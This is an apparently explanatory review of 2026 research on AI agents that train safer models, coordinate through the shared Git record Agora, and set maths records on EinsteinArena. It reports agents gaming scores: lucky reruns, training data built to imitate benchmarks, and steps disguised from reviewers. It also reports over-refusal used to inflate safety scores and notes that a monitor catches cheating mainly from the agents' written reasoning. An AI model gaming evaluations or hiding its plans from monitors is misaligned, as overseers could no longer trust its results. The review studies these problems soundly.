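More hill-climbing did not always make a model safer in the audit. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri rating of 7.5, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, while a method from the bottom raised it to 8.1. For prompt injection, the middle method reduced the rating from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't say whether the benefit levels off, but it would be unwise to assume that later hill-climbing improves safety as much as earlier hill-climbing does.

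They also ran two teams of twelve agents for a week on much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The teams worked on ten kinds of harm at once and were scored with Petri. Both models improved on all ten. The easiest way to score higher was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so Chen and colleagues disqualified any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 broke this rule. On the 32B model, the best permitted method scored 21.6 out of 100, while a disqualified method that made the model less useful scored 48.0.

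### What the capability check lets through

The main experiment also checked every trained model's general ability with short versions of three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following scores fell for every one. For prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The test has only 200 prompts, so its intervals are wide. For example, an untrained model that gets 70% right has an interval of about 64% to 76%, and a trained model that gets 58% right has an interval of about 51% to 65%. These overlap, so the method passes despite a 12-point loss.

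Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that capability is unchanged. Anthropic is less careful in its own summary of the study, where it says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities" for all ten failures. Measured capability fell in all ten cases, which is hard to put down to chance. If a rise and a fall were equally likely each time, ten falls would happen about once in a thousand tries. Several runs share a target model and therefore a baseline, though, so the result is somewhat less remarkable than that figure suggests.

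A stricter check would not need many more prompts. The same 200 prompts are used before and after training, so one could count how many the model got right before and wrong after, and the reverse. This usually detects smaller losses than comparing two separate intervals, because it removes the variation in difficulty between prompts.

One might also expect the loss from this kind of training. A model that learns to ignore a user's pressure may learn to ignore other things the user adds, such as a request for a particular format. To prevent this, the agent that developed the winning deception method included training examples in which the model should obey such requests, but instruction-following still dropped.

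### Thirty human ideas

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of work in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, ran the training for each three times from different random starting points, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

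The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. That average includes three failures for which no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The humans submitted a written proposal that they could not revise, and they never saw a score, while the agents got feedback after every attempt and could report the best of roughly 150. The researcher with the best deception idea described its settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

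Anthropic's summary gives a more dramatic result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 85% is an average over the winners of several runs, while the 20% covers all six human ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, according to the same summary.

On deception, the best human and the best agent arrived at the same basic method. Both noticed that the model gave the right answer when asked neutrally but abandoned it under pressure, so both trained it to give its neutral answer under pressure too. The human focused the training on questions where pressure changed the model's answer. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

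Five agents cost at most $960 for a full 48-hour run, at roughly $4 an hour each for the language model and excluding the GPUs. By comparison, a human researcher at $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for one idea.

### Do human directions help?

Chen and colleagues also used the human ideas as starting points. They ran 30 teams that each began with one human proposal and 30 that chose their own approach, on the same failures and models. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

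In those runs, all five agents in a guided team started from the same idea, so the result is little evidence about whether giving agents different ideas helps. A second experiment, on jailbreaks, tested that directly. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got five different ideas, one per agent. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

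The five different ideas made the teams more varied at first. Their entropy started at 1.9 bits, or nearly four effective directions, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one effective direction.

This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that agents with different starting directions stayed diverse and scored much higher, but the two studies tested different kinds of guidance. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague hints, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs complete proposals. Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence on their own question because they ran seven teams of each kind instead of one. The studies roughly agree about ready-made ideas, which also did badly in the earlier development runs, although Claude had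 written those ideas.

Another difference is that every team in the later study, guided or not, began with a literature review of methods that people had already found useful. In the earlier study, a hint may have been the only thing that drew an agent's attention to a neglected area. The problems also differ. Researchers have published many remedies for jailbreaks, whereas the weak-to-strong agents started from four baselines that all worked poorly. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the Opus 4.6 used by the earlier team, so it may need less help. Nobody has yet given vague hints to agents in the later study's setup, which would be the obvious way to find out which of these differences matters.

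### Agreeing on published methods

Most teams settled on one kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it had started to score better.

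The agents had good reason to keep converging on self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. In a further experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the kinds of training the agents could use. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though the agents could construct almost any data they liked. When the agents could also use self-distillation, the best result rose to 18.7%. Without restrictions, it was 26.4%.

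Chen and colleagues report that diversity does not correlate with performance, because diversity declined only slightly, averaged over the ten main runs, while the best score kept improving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the best score so far can never go down and tends to rise whatever happens to diversity. A better test would compare many teams on the same problem to see whether the more diverse ones finish with higher scores. The jailbreak experiment comes closer to this, but the difference in diversity disappeared too soon to support much of a conclusion.

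Two extra runs required the agents to propose more original methods. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the literature and rejected any method it rated 60 or lower out of 100 for surprise. On sycophancy, the winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64, and the share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34%. On power seeking, the surprise rating rose from 42 to 66, but the share of the gap closed stayed at 41%.

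In the Petri audits, the novel power-seeking method was much safer than the conventional one, although its benchmark score was unchanged. The novel sycophancy method had improved its benchmark score, but in the audit it was worse than the conventional method and barely better than no training. With one run on each failure, these results don't show whether novelty helps or hurts, but they are a good reason not to choose between methods on the benchmark score alone.

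### Taking away the forum and the literature review

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with parts of the laboratory removed to see which ones matter, and compared the best scores after 150 methods. The complete system closed 23.3% of the gap. Without the forum and the leaderboard, the five agents could not see one another's work, and the system closed 17.1%. The literature review seemed to matter even more. In two runs without internet access, the team with a stored review closed 29.4%, compared with 20.7% for the team without one.

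Each figure comes from a single run, so the apparent gains of about six points from sharing results and nearly nine from the review may not be reliable. The team with a review and no internet also beat the complete system by about six points, and there is no obvious reason why losing the internet should help as much as losing the forum hurts. Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps. The forum may well be useful, but we can't tell from this experiment.

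### Thirty-nine cases of cheating

After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious case and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewers. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun of one that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

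The low figure is encouraging after the tricks in the weak-to-strong experiment, though it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents often wrote their plans to cheat in their reasoning, which made the cheating easier to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor therefore found most of it, but warns that this may not hold for future models. An agent that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to detect, especially if it cheated only by rerunning a method, which can look like an ordinary attempt to replicate a result.

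### Sonnet 5 trains an early Opus 4.8

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to how a company might use such agents, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 is slightly the weaker of the two, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

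Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It worked on all ten failures together, with the Petri score as the measure of success. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

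That is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It received Petri scores throughout and kept the solution that scored best, so Petri is not an independent test here, although it was for the small models. The production training also has to address many problems besides these ten. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning that may follow.

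The same caution applies to the reduction in data. Chen and colleagues point out that the openly documented model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Llama 2-Chat more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic calls the new solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Those larger datasets were used to shape a model's behaviour much more broadly, so the ratios don't show how much data a company could leave out.

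## Thirteen agents sharing a Git record: Agora

Chen and colleagues could not tell how much their forum had helped, because they ran only one team without it. Agora, which NVIDIA researchers published in September 2026, relies almost entirely on a shared Git record to coordinate its agents. Nobody planned the work, assigned research directions or reviewed proposals. Thirteen agents worked on one problem for nearly twelve days, choosing their own experiments based on what the others had published. They made nearly all of their progress in the first day.

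### Every finding is a commit

Each commit in Git records its parent, the earlier version it started from. In Agora, a contribution's parents are the findings it builds on. A contribution can have several parents, which lets an agent combine two lines of work, and anyone can trace a result back through the steps that led to it. *agenthub*, an earlier companion to Autoresearch, paired a Git repository with a message board for agents. In Agora the messages are commits too, so failed experiments and untested ideas are part of the history in the same way as working programs.

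Agents label each commit with its type and can make up further labels. The type determines how many points the commit gives to the work it builds on.

| Type | What it contains | Points for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The outcome of an experiment, good or bad | 5 |
| Insight | An interpretation of earlier findings | 5 |
| Hypothesis | A concrete proposal that nobody has tested | 5 |
| Report | A summary of several contributions | 5 |
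| Verification | A rerun of another account's work | 20 if confirmed, 10 if partly confirmed, −20 if it fails |
| Endorsement | Approval after reading the work | 0 |
| Work in progress | A notice of what an agent is doing now | 0 |

An agent gets a summary of the record from a command called "analyze". Once it has picked a parent, it downloads exactly that version, makes one change and runs the evaluator. It then commits everything another agent would need to repeat the experiment. In the 12-day run, the agents' descriptions usually gave the parent's score, the change, the expected and actual scores, and ideas for others to follow up. Before starting over, the agent posts anything else it has learned, such as a hypothesis or a check of another agent's result.

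The summary includes the best scores. It also includes unverified results, disputed verifications and open hypotheses, so that an agent can check something instead of extending it. Other lists show the work with the most descendants, promising results with at most two descendants, and work with no follow-up.

### Scoring a finding by what others do with it

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure of quality that agents could not raise by endorsing one another or citing themselves. Each contribution u therefore has an evidence score:

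S(u) = Σ w(v)

The sum runs over every contribution v that builds directly on u and comes from a different account, and w(v) is the number of points for v in the table.

Suppose worker 1 posts a result and then extends it twice, which adds nothing to its score. Worker 2 extends it (+5), worker 3 draws an insight from it (+5), worker 4 confirms it (+20), worker 5 endorses it (0) and worker 6 fails to reproduce it (−20). The score is 10. If worker 6 then finds a mistake in its own rerun and posts a confirmation, only the newer verdict counts, so the −20 becomes +20 and the score rises to 50.

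The score has some gaps. A failed extension earns its parent 5 points, the same as a successful one, so a dead end can score well if enough agents try it. A confirmation is worth four extensions even when rerunning the code takes little effort. The ban on self-citation applies to accounts rather than agents, so two copies of one model count as independent judges if they use different accounts. In the run, a launcher put each new session on whichever account was free, and eight of the accounts ran the same three models.

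### Setting a model's weights without training it

The agents had to set the weights of an untrained language model. They could use 141 published models, or donors, from 32 families, including GPT-2, Llama and Mamba, but they could not use training text or gradient descent, the usual method of training. The target model has about 120 million parameters. It alternates attention layers, which draw on earlier tokens, with simplified state-space layers, which here combine each token with the few before it. Zhang and colleagues chose its dimensions so that no donor's weights would fit directly.

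The evaluator measured bits per byte, where lower is better, on 200 web texts. The target scored 3.39 with random weights, and a conventionally trained GPT-2 of similar size scores about 1.0. The instructions set an ambitious goal of 2.5.

The workers were sessions of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. They received a two-page brief and, as far as the surviving records show, a prompt of a few lines. The brief and the prompt suggested no approach apart from one simple example method. Five workers started on 27 April and eight more on 28 April. By 8 May the record held 1,703 contributions, of which 1,124 included a score.

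In the first scored attempt, an agent copied pieces of GPT-2 and Mamba wherever they could fit. The result scored 4.68, worse than random weights, and the agent published the failure with an explanation. Half an hour later, the same account reached 2.52 by having the model predict every token according to its frequency in GPT-2's predictions. Within another hour, it reached 2.13 by also using the current token. By the 18th scored attempt, about 13 hours after the first, the best score was 1.930.

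The final score was 1.899. The first 18 attempts produced about 98% of the improvement, and the other 1,106 improved the score by the remaining 0.03. The agents had closed 61% of the gap to the trained GPT-2 by the 18th attempt and 62% by the end. Eight of the thirteen workers had not yet started at the time of the 18th attempt.

The agents attributed the plateau to a method that made too little use of the model's middle layers, but they did not test this explanation separately. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes similar plateaus on other problems. On a version of the Autoresearch task, four parallel agents did no better than one, and teams that communicated also slowed down. The paper's remedy is to clear the agents' sessions from time to time. Agora's launcher already replaced finished sessions with new ones, so its plateau is unlikely to be due to long conversations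 alone.

### The winning method

The best method copies the donors' predictions rather than their weights. It takes six donors that share GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and records their predictions for what follows each token, using 28 lead-ins such as a comma or the word "the". It averages these predictions into a table with a row for every current token and a column for every next token. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a table, reduces this to 671 numbers for each row and column, plus one for how common each token is overall. These 672 numbers exactly fit the target's input and output layers. With the layers in between switched off, the network is a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The method then switches some of the middle layers back on with small, hand-set weights, mostly so that they average over earlier tokens and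 give the model a little context.

The code is less tidy than this description, because it is a chain of 73 modules, each of which loads the previous one and modifies the model it returns. The agents also tuned many constants. For example, GPT-2 small gets a weight of 0.725 in the average, and three attention layers write their output back at a scale of −0.0025. In the middle layers, the agents introduced each constant as a single change to the best version so far and kept it because the score improved.

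### One line of descent and many identical scores

Most of the later work followed one narrow line of descent, with side branches that the agents soon abandoned. The team set 232 new records, and at least one other account built on 194 of them within six hours. For those 194, the median was three accounts.

The winner's ancestry includes work by 15 accounts, and 115 of its 144 parent links connect two different accounts. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that no single worker assembled the method. But if thirteen equally active workers always extended the leading version, regardless of who wrote it, about 133 of the 144 links would connect different accounts. The 115 links show that sessions freely built on one another's work, but not that the method needed many workers.

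The agents also repeated a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues found 523 pairs in which two accounts posted exactly the same score, 76% of them less than an hour apart. Excluding verifications and cases where one contribution built on the other leaves 499 pairs, 79% of them less than an hour apart. The number of pairs overstates the number of repeated experiments, since five accounts with the same score make ten pairs. Equal scores can also come from rerunning a shared parent or from different methods, so not every pair is a duplicated discovery.

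*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, describes how such duplication happens in CORAL, another system whose agents share notes and choose their own experiments. Two agents started from the same program, added the same missing feature and posted the same score two minutes apart. The second agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the first had posted. After both noticed the overlap, the second agent posted a note claiming the next feature, but the first built that feature too because it had not reread the notes.

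Agora's work-in-progress label is meant for such claims. The eight later workers also had an unofficial way to avoid overlap outside the shared record, because they shared a machine and could list one another's running programs. Several, including the one that wrote the winning module, reported choosing an experiment after looking at what the others were running.

*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Git-based system, built at Meta, that includes live activity logs. On a benchmark where agents reconstruct programs, about one in six workers stopped without publishing after finding that equivalent work already existed. This kept duplicates out of the record, but those workers had already used computing power on them.

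### A ranking that favours neglected work

Agora tries to counter crowding with a ranking that recommends what to work on next. It gives each candidate v a value:

U(v) = 100 Q(v) + C √(log(N + 1) / (n(v) + 1)) + 100 D / √(1 + ρ(v))

The first term, Q(v), favours good results. It is the candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A hypothesis has no score, so it ranks with the worst.

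The second term favours candidates with few descendants. N is the number of follow-on contributions in the whole project, and n(v) is the number of descendants that other accounts have added to v. C sets the strength of the term and is normally 15. Confirmed verifications count as descendants, so checking a result makes the system slightly less likely to recommend it.

The third term rewards originality. The server turns each written description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ρ(v) counts the other contributions whose descriptions are nearly identical to v's. D sets the size of the bonus and is 0.5 by default. An agent could earn the bonus by describing an old experiment in new words, because the server compares descriptions, not code.

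Suppose the project has 1,000 follow-on contributions. The leading result has 99 descendants and 24 near-copies, so with the default settings its value is 100 + 4 + 10 = 114. A result that beats only 60% of the others but has no descendants or near-copies gets 60 + 39 + 50 = 149, which ranks it well above the leader. The leader remains visible because Agora presents its recommendations under separate headings for refining leading results, extending less popular ones and trying something new. The formula doesn't use the evidence score.

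The ranking also has a design flaw. It is supposed to encourage more exploration when the top results are bunched together, by raising C to as much as three times its normal value. It detects bunching by comparing the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scores, but when lower scores are better, these are among the worst results. In this run the best scores were crowded around 1.90, but the rule would respond only if the bad scores were crowded together.

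### The changes of 2 May

Zhang and colleagues added this ranking in the middle of the run. By 2 May the best score had stalled at about 1.904, and more than a third of activity was in one cluster of similar descriptions. The researchers had loosened the threshold for grouping descriptions. Without that change, the largest cluster would have held only about 8% of the activity.

Besides the ranking, the researchers added a view that showed how concentrated the work was. That evening they also restarted the eight later workers with a new prompt, which told them to read this view first and to prefer neglected work if the largest cluster held more than 30% of the activity. The workers also had to explain any idea that failed.

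The workers' behaviour changed immediately. On 3 May, 86% of their descriptions mentioned the new views or recommendations, up from under 1%. Within three hours of the restart, one worker got a useful result from a state-space layer and another added the layer to the leading method, lowering the score to 1.9028.

The change may have come from the new views, which showed the agents where the gaps were, or from the new prompt, which told them to look for gaps. The eight workers received both on the same evening, so the data can't separate the two. The other five workers could serve as a comparison if they saw the views without getting a new prompt, but no record of their prompt survives. They were slower to start mentioning the views, which appeared in 26% of their descriptions on 3 May and 66% on 5 May, then fell to 29% by 8 May.

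The agents might also have turned to the state-space layers without intervention. On 1 May, one of them had already improved the score by making an attention layer average over earlier tokens, and the first successful state-space edit did much the same thing in another layer. The best score fell by only about 0.005 after the changes, a third of one percent of the total improvement.

People also intervened in smaller ways. One researcher ran three agent sessions by hand, and one of those sessions made a small adjustment that is part of the winner's ancestry. On 5 May, a worker posted an untested hypothesis with a placeholder score of −1. Because lower scores are better, Agora listed it as the best result, and the researchers had to remove the value from the database.

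### What 165 successful verifications show

The agents posted 165 verifications of 95 contributions, always from a different account than the one that made the contribution, and none reported a failure. This is less remarkable than it would be in most fields, because the evaluator is deterministic. It uses the same texts and random seed every time, so the same code on the same kind of hardware gives exactly the same score.

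These are tests of reproducibility as the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it, which involves the original data and code. Replicability involves collecting new data, which no verifier in Agora had to do. A successful rerun shows that the author committed all the necessary code and reported the score honestly, which is useful to know because some of the agents in AgentRxiv made up their results. It doesn't show that a method would work on other texts or that the author's explanation of it is right.

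None of the 95 rerun contributions failed to reproduce. In a random sample, that would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but the agents chose what to rerun, and any failed attempts they didn't post would be missing from the record. The agents had checked 40 of the winner's 144 ancestors.

The verifications are least informative about the late improvements. Scores can differ slightly between types of GPU, so verifiers had instructions in the brief to accept differences of about 0.001. One verifier found a gap of 0.0012 and still posted a confirmation, attributing the difference to the hardware. But from 5 May to the end of the run, the best score improved by only about 0.0005, and the last record beat the previous one by 0.0000003. A rerun on another type of GPU could confirm both the old record and the new one without showing that the new one was better.

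### The comparisons that are missing

Zhang and colleagues say that measuring Agora's effect on the pace of discovery would require running the same models with the same computing budget but without the shared record, which they did not do. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on other problems, giving each agent the same resources whether it communicated or worked independently. In one test, agents had to minimise the size of a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best independent agent reached 3,160. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents get less reliable feedback about their progress, two communicating agents did no better than the better of two independent ones. Communication also tended to worsen results when the agents had little computing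 time.

Sharing may well have helped Agora's agents, because they had a clear score and plenty of time. The run gives little direct evidence of this, though. A single account made 85% of the total improvement, taking the score from 3.39 to 2.13 in the first hour and a half of scored attempts, and thirteen agents working separately might have reached the final 1.93 without much trouble. To isolate the value of a shared history, Shah and colleagues suggest restarting two runs from the same solution with equal computing budgets and letting only one read the earlier work. In Agora, the 18th attempt would be a natural starting point.

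The other missing control is a held-out test. The agents selected every part of the method on the same 200 texts, and Zhang and colleagues report no score on any others. Overfitting can't plausibly explain the early fall of almost 1.5 bits per byte, but it could easily explain some of the tiny gains that followed. When Shah and colleagues' agents worked on a different kind of language model, a quick test on 128 examples put five of twelve pairs of models in the wrong order, and a test on 512 examples put only one pair in the wrong order. Agora's agents were comparing methods whose scores differed only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

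*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes another way to check for overfitting. One agent developed a method using a validation set, then a fresh agent without access to that set tried to rebuild the method from a very short description. Legitimate methods largely still worked when the description was cut to 32 tokens, while gains from exploiting the validation set disappeared. Agora's basic idea, a compressed bigram table made from GPT-2's predictions, fits easily into such a description, but its dozens of tuned constants do not. Scoring the 18th attempt and the final version on a few thousand fresh texts would be a simpler test, and would show how much of the last 0.03 of improvement carries over to new text.

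## An open arena for mathematical records: EinsteinArena

Late in the Agora run, nobody could tell whether a tiny gain was real or an accident of the 200 test texts. Many open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because a computer can check the result. EinsteinArena is a public platform where AI agents compete for rank on such problems and read one another's work. Together AI, the AI cloud company that runs the platform, reports in *EinsteinArena* (2026) that it opened on 19 March 2026. The agents belong to different people and run on different models. Their best-known result is an arrangement of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 593.

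### What agents submit and what they can read

An owner enters an agent by giving it a file of instructions for using the platform. The agent can then list the open problems and read each one's exact statement, the required submission format and the code of the verifier, the program that scores submissions. It submits a construction, usually a list of numbers such as the coordinates of points. The verifier runs in a sandbox, and the platform posts the score on a public leaderboard. To take first place, an agent has to beat the leader's score by a minimum margin.

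Agents can also download earlier solutions, so a newcomer can start from the leader's coordinates. Each problem has a discussion thread for methods, questions and failed attempts. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), James Zou, one of the platform's creators, compared this mix of competition and sharing to human research communities.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, which you can check by arranging coins around a coin. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed in 1694 about whether a thirteenth sphere would fit, and no one proved that it wouldn't until 1953. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions they have a lower bound, from the best arrangement found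 so far, and a proven upper bound.

Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University raised the lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 to 592. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs, raised it to 593 in May 2025, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*. EinsteinArena's initial target was 594.

If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the origin, and any two of them must be at least 2 apart. A plain yes or no would not tell an agent how close it was to a valid arrangement, so the verifier adds up the overlaps:

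penalty = Σ max(0, 2 − distance between two centres)

The penalty is a sum over all 176,121 pairs of the 594 spheres. Two centres 1.9 apart add 0.1 to it, and two centres 2.5 apart add nothing. An arrangement improves the record only if its penalty is exactly zero.

Agents made slow progress until 8 April, when one called alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a new structure and a penalty of 0.0119. Some of the spheres still overlapped slightly. Over the following hours, CHRONOS, KawaiiCorgi and alpha_omega_agents reduced the penalty by many orders of magnitude while keeping the same pattern of 17,088 critical pairs of spheres. According to CHRONOS's own website, Project Forty2, CHRONOS discovered that arrangements which seem rigid can still improve through changes of about 10⁻⁸, and competitors adopted the idea.

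The verifier then became the obstacle, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to distinguish a small enough overlap from none. Together AI had to improve the verifier overnight and eventually raised its precision to 80 digits.

With better precision available, the agents used LSQR, a 1982 algorithm for large systems of linear equations. Here, each contact between two spheres gives an equation, and solving the equations together gives the small shifts that bring the distances closer to 2. According to Together AI, LSQR cut the penalty from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The spheres still overlapped slightly, so the agents finally rounded the coordinates, for example from 1.9999… to 2. Together AI credits several agents with this final refinement, and KawaiiCorgi submitted the version with zero penalty.

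The agents had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres by 11 April. Together AI credits them collectively and does not say which agent first exceeded 594.

### Why 604 spheres fit

The 604-sphere arrangement is regular enough to check largely by hand. It has 496 centres with whole-number coordinates. Sixteen of these have a single coordinate of 2 or −2 among the first eight, and the other 480 have four coordinates of 1 or −1. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres contain the same 496 centres.

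The other 108 centres use three perpendicular directions in the last three coordinates:

u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3

Ninety-six of them have ±1 in two of the first eight coordinates and ±√2 times one of these directions in the last three. The other 12 are zero in the first eight coordinates and combine two of the directions in the last three, as in √2(u₁ + u₂).

Two centres are at least 2 apart exactly when their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is at most 2. When one centre is among the 96 and the other is a whole-number centre with a 1 or −1 among its last three coordinates, the construction ensures that they share at most one non-zero position among the first eight, which contributes at most 1. The last three coordinates contribute at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, so the total is below 2 and the spheres don't overlap. If the three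 directions had pointed along the coordinate axes instead of being tilted, the last three coordinates could have contributed √2, for a total of about 2.41, and the spheres would have overlapped.

The lower bound of 604 in dimension 11 still stands. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions*, list it in a table they revised in 2026, with an upper bound of 868. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, improved the bounds in nineteen other dimensions in September. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports that agents in a separate system, Station, found new arrangements of 604 spheres, but none of 605.

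In *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, Kamenetsky (2026) has already used a 604-point arrangement in dimension 11 to set a record in dimension 59, after checking the arrangement in exact arithmetic. Each pair of opposite points in the arrangement contributes up to 14,388 points to the construction in dimension 59.

### Eleven records, then twelve

By 11 April, Together AI counted 11 problems on which the arena had the best known result, and by May the count was 12. The April list includes the kissing number problem, packings of circles and hexagons, bounds on functions, and a problem related to the prime number theorem.

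The records improve on earlier results by very different amounts. Together AI's *EinsteinArena new SOTA* (2026), a list of results as of 1 April, includes a 4.5% improvement on a problem about polynomials whose values stay small, from 1.340925 to 1.280932. An improvement of 0.0000002 on the Tammes problem, which asks how far apart 50 points on a sphere can be, also counts as one record.

Some gains also come from enlarging the search space. In the second autocorrelation inequality, an agent submits a function made of many flat steps, and the score measures how evenly the function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Previous solutions used 50,000 steps. Together AI's agent doubled that to 100,000, and others refined the result until JSAgent reached 0.962214. ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. Splitting every step in two leaves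 the function unchanged, so a finer function can always match a coarser one and usually has room to improve on it. A student had also given ClaudeExplorer suggestions, so the agents did not achieve all of these results on their own.

Sharing did not always lead to a record. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how small the largest overlap between a function and its shifted complement can be, more than ten agents submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads. By mid-April, none had beaten the solution that Together AI's internal agents had found. A construction gives only an upper bound on this minimum. Improving the lower bound takes a proof, and Wesley reports that Station's agents improved it substantially.

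### What exact checking settles

If an agent tries a million arrangements and finds one with no overlaps, that arrangement is valid, however lucky the search was. The coordinates are the result, so the score doesn't have to be checked on held-out data. The scores in Wen and colleagues' experiment and in Agora, by contrast, were estimates from a sample of test data.

Exact checking also lets competitors use one another's work without trusting one another. CHRONOS could download the coordinates of alpha_omega_agents' arrangement and compute the overlaps, without any information about who had built that agent or how it had found the arrangement.

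All this depends on the verifier, since a faulty one gives the same wrong score every time. The organisers often had to strengthen theirs against invalid solutions and numerical errors. Some checks are less exact than the kissing-number check. For the prime number problem, a submission has to satisfy a condition for every x from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only ten million random values, none larger than ten times the largest index in the submission. A submission that violated the condition only at larger values would pass, so a passing score is not a proven bound until someone checks the remaining values.

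The verifier for the polynomial problem has a similar but harmless gap. It takes the largest value at a million points on a circle, so it could miss a peak between two of them. A polynomial of degree 69 can't change much over such a short distance, so the error is at most about 0.02%, far less than the 4.5% improvement.

Publishing the verifier's code makes such faults easier to exploit but also easier for outsiders to find. For the kissing number, people can bypass the verifier, as the calculation with the tilted directions shows.

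Exact scores also don't show who deserves the credit. The minimum margin prevents an agent from taking first place with a plain copy, but a slightly refined copy may be enough. KawaiiCorgi submitted the overlap-free kissing arrangement, but its structure came from alpha_omega_agents. An agent that cared only about rank would do better to finish refining a promising arrangement before sharing it, which would defeat the purpose of the platform.

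The leaderboard may also draw agents towards the current leader. The organisers found that most submissions were near-duplicates or refinements of the same solution, and only a few had an unusual structure. Refining the same solution is risky with a penalty like the one for the kissing number, because an arrangement with a small overlap may never reach zero, while a better structure may start with a larger overlap. Every agent could see the scores, so we can't tell from the arena how much they caused the submissions to be similar.

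### Did the exchange cause the discoveries?

EinsteinArena's organisers had to infer which earlier work each submission built on, whereas Agora's agents declared it. The organisers described each kissing-number submission with 140 measurements and treated the most similar earlier submission as its parent if the two were similar enough. For submissions by different agents, this meant a distance of at most about 73% of the median between all pairs of submissions. Half of all pairs are closer than the median, so this is not a demanding test. It also can't distinguish copying from two agents reaching the same structure independently.

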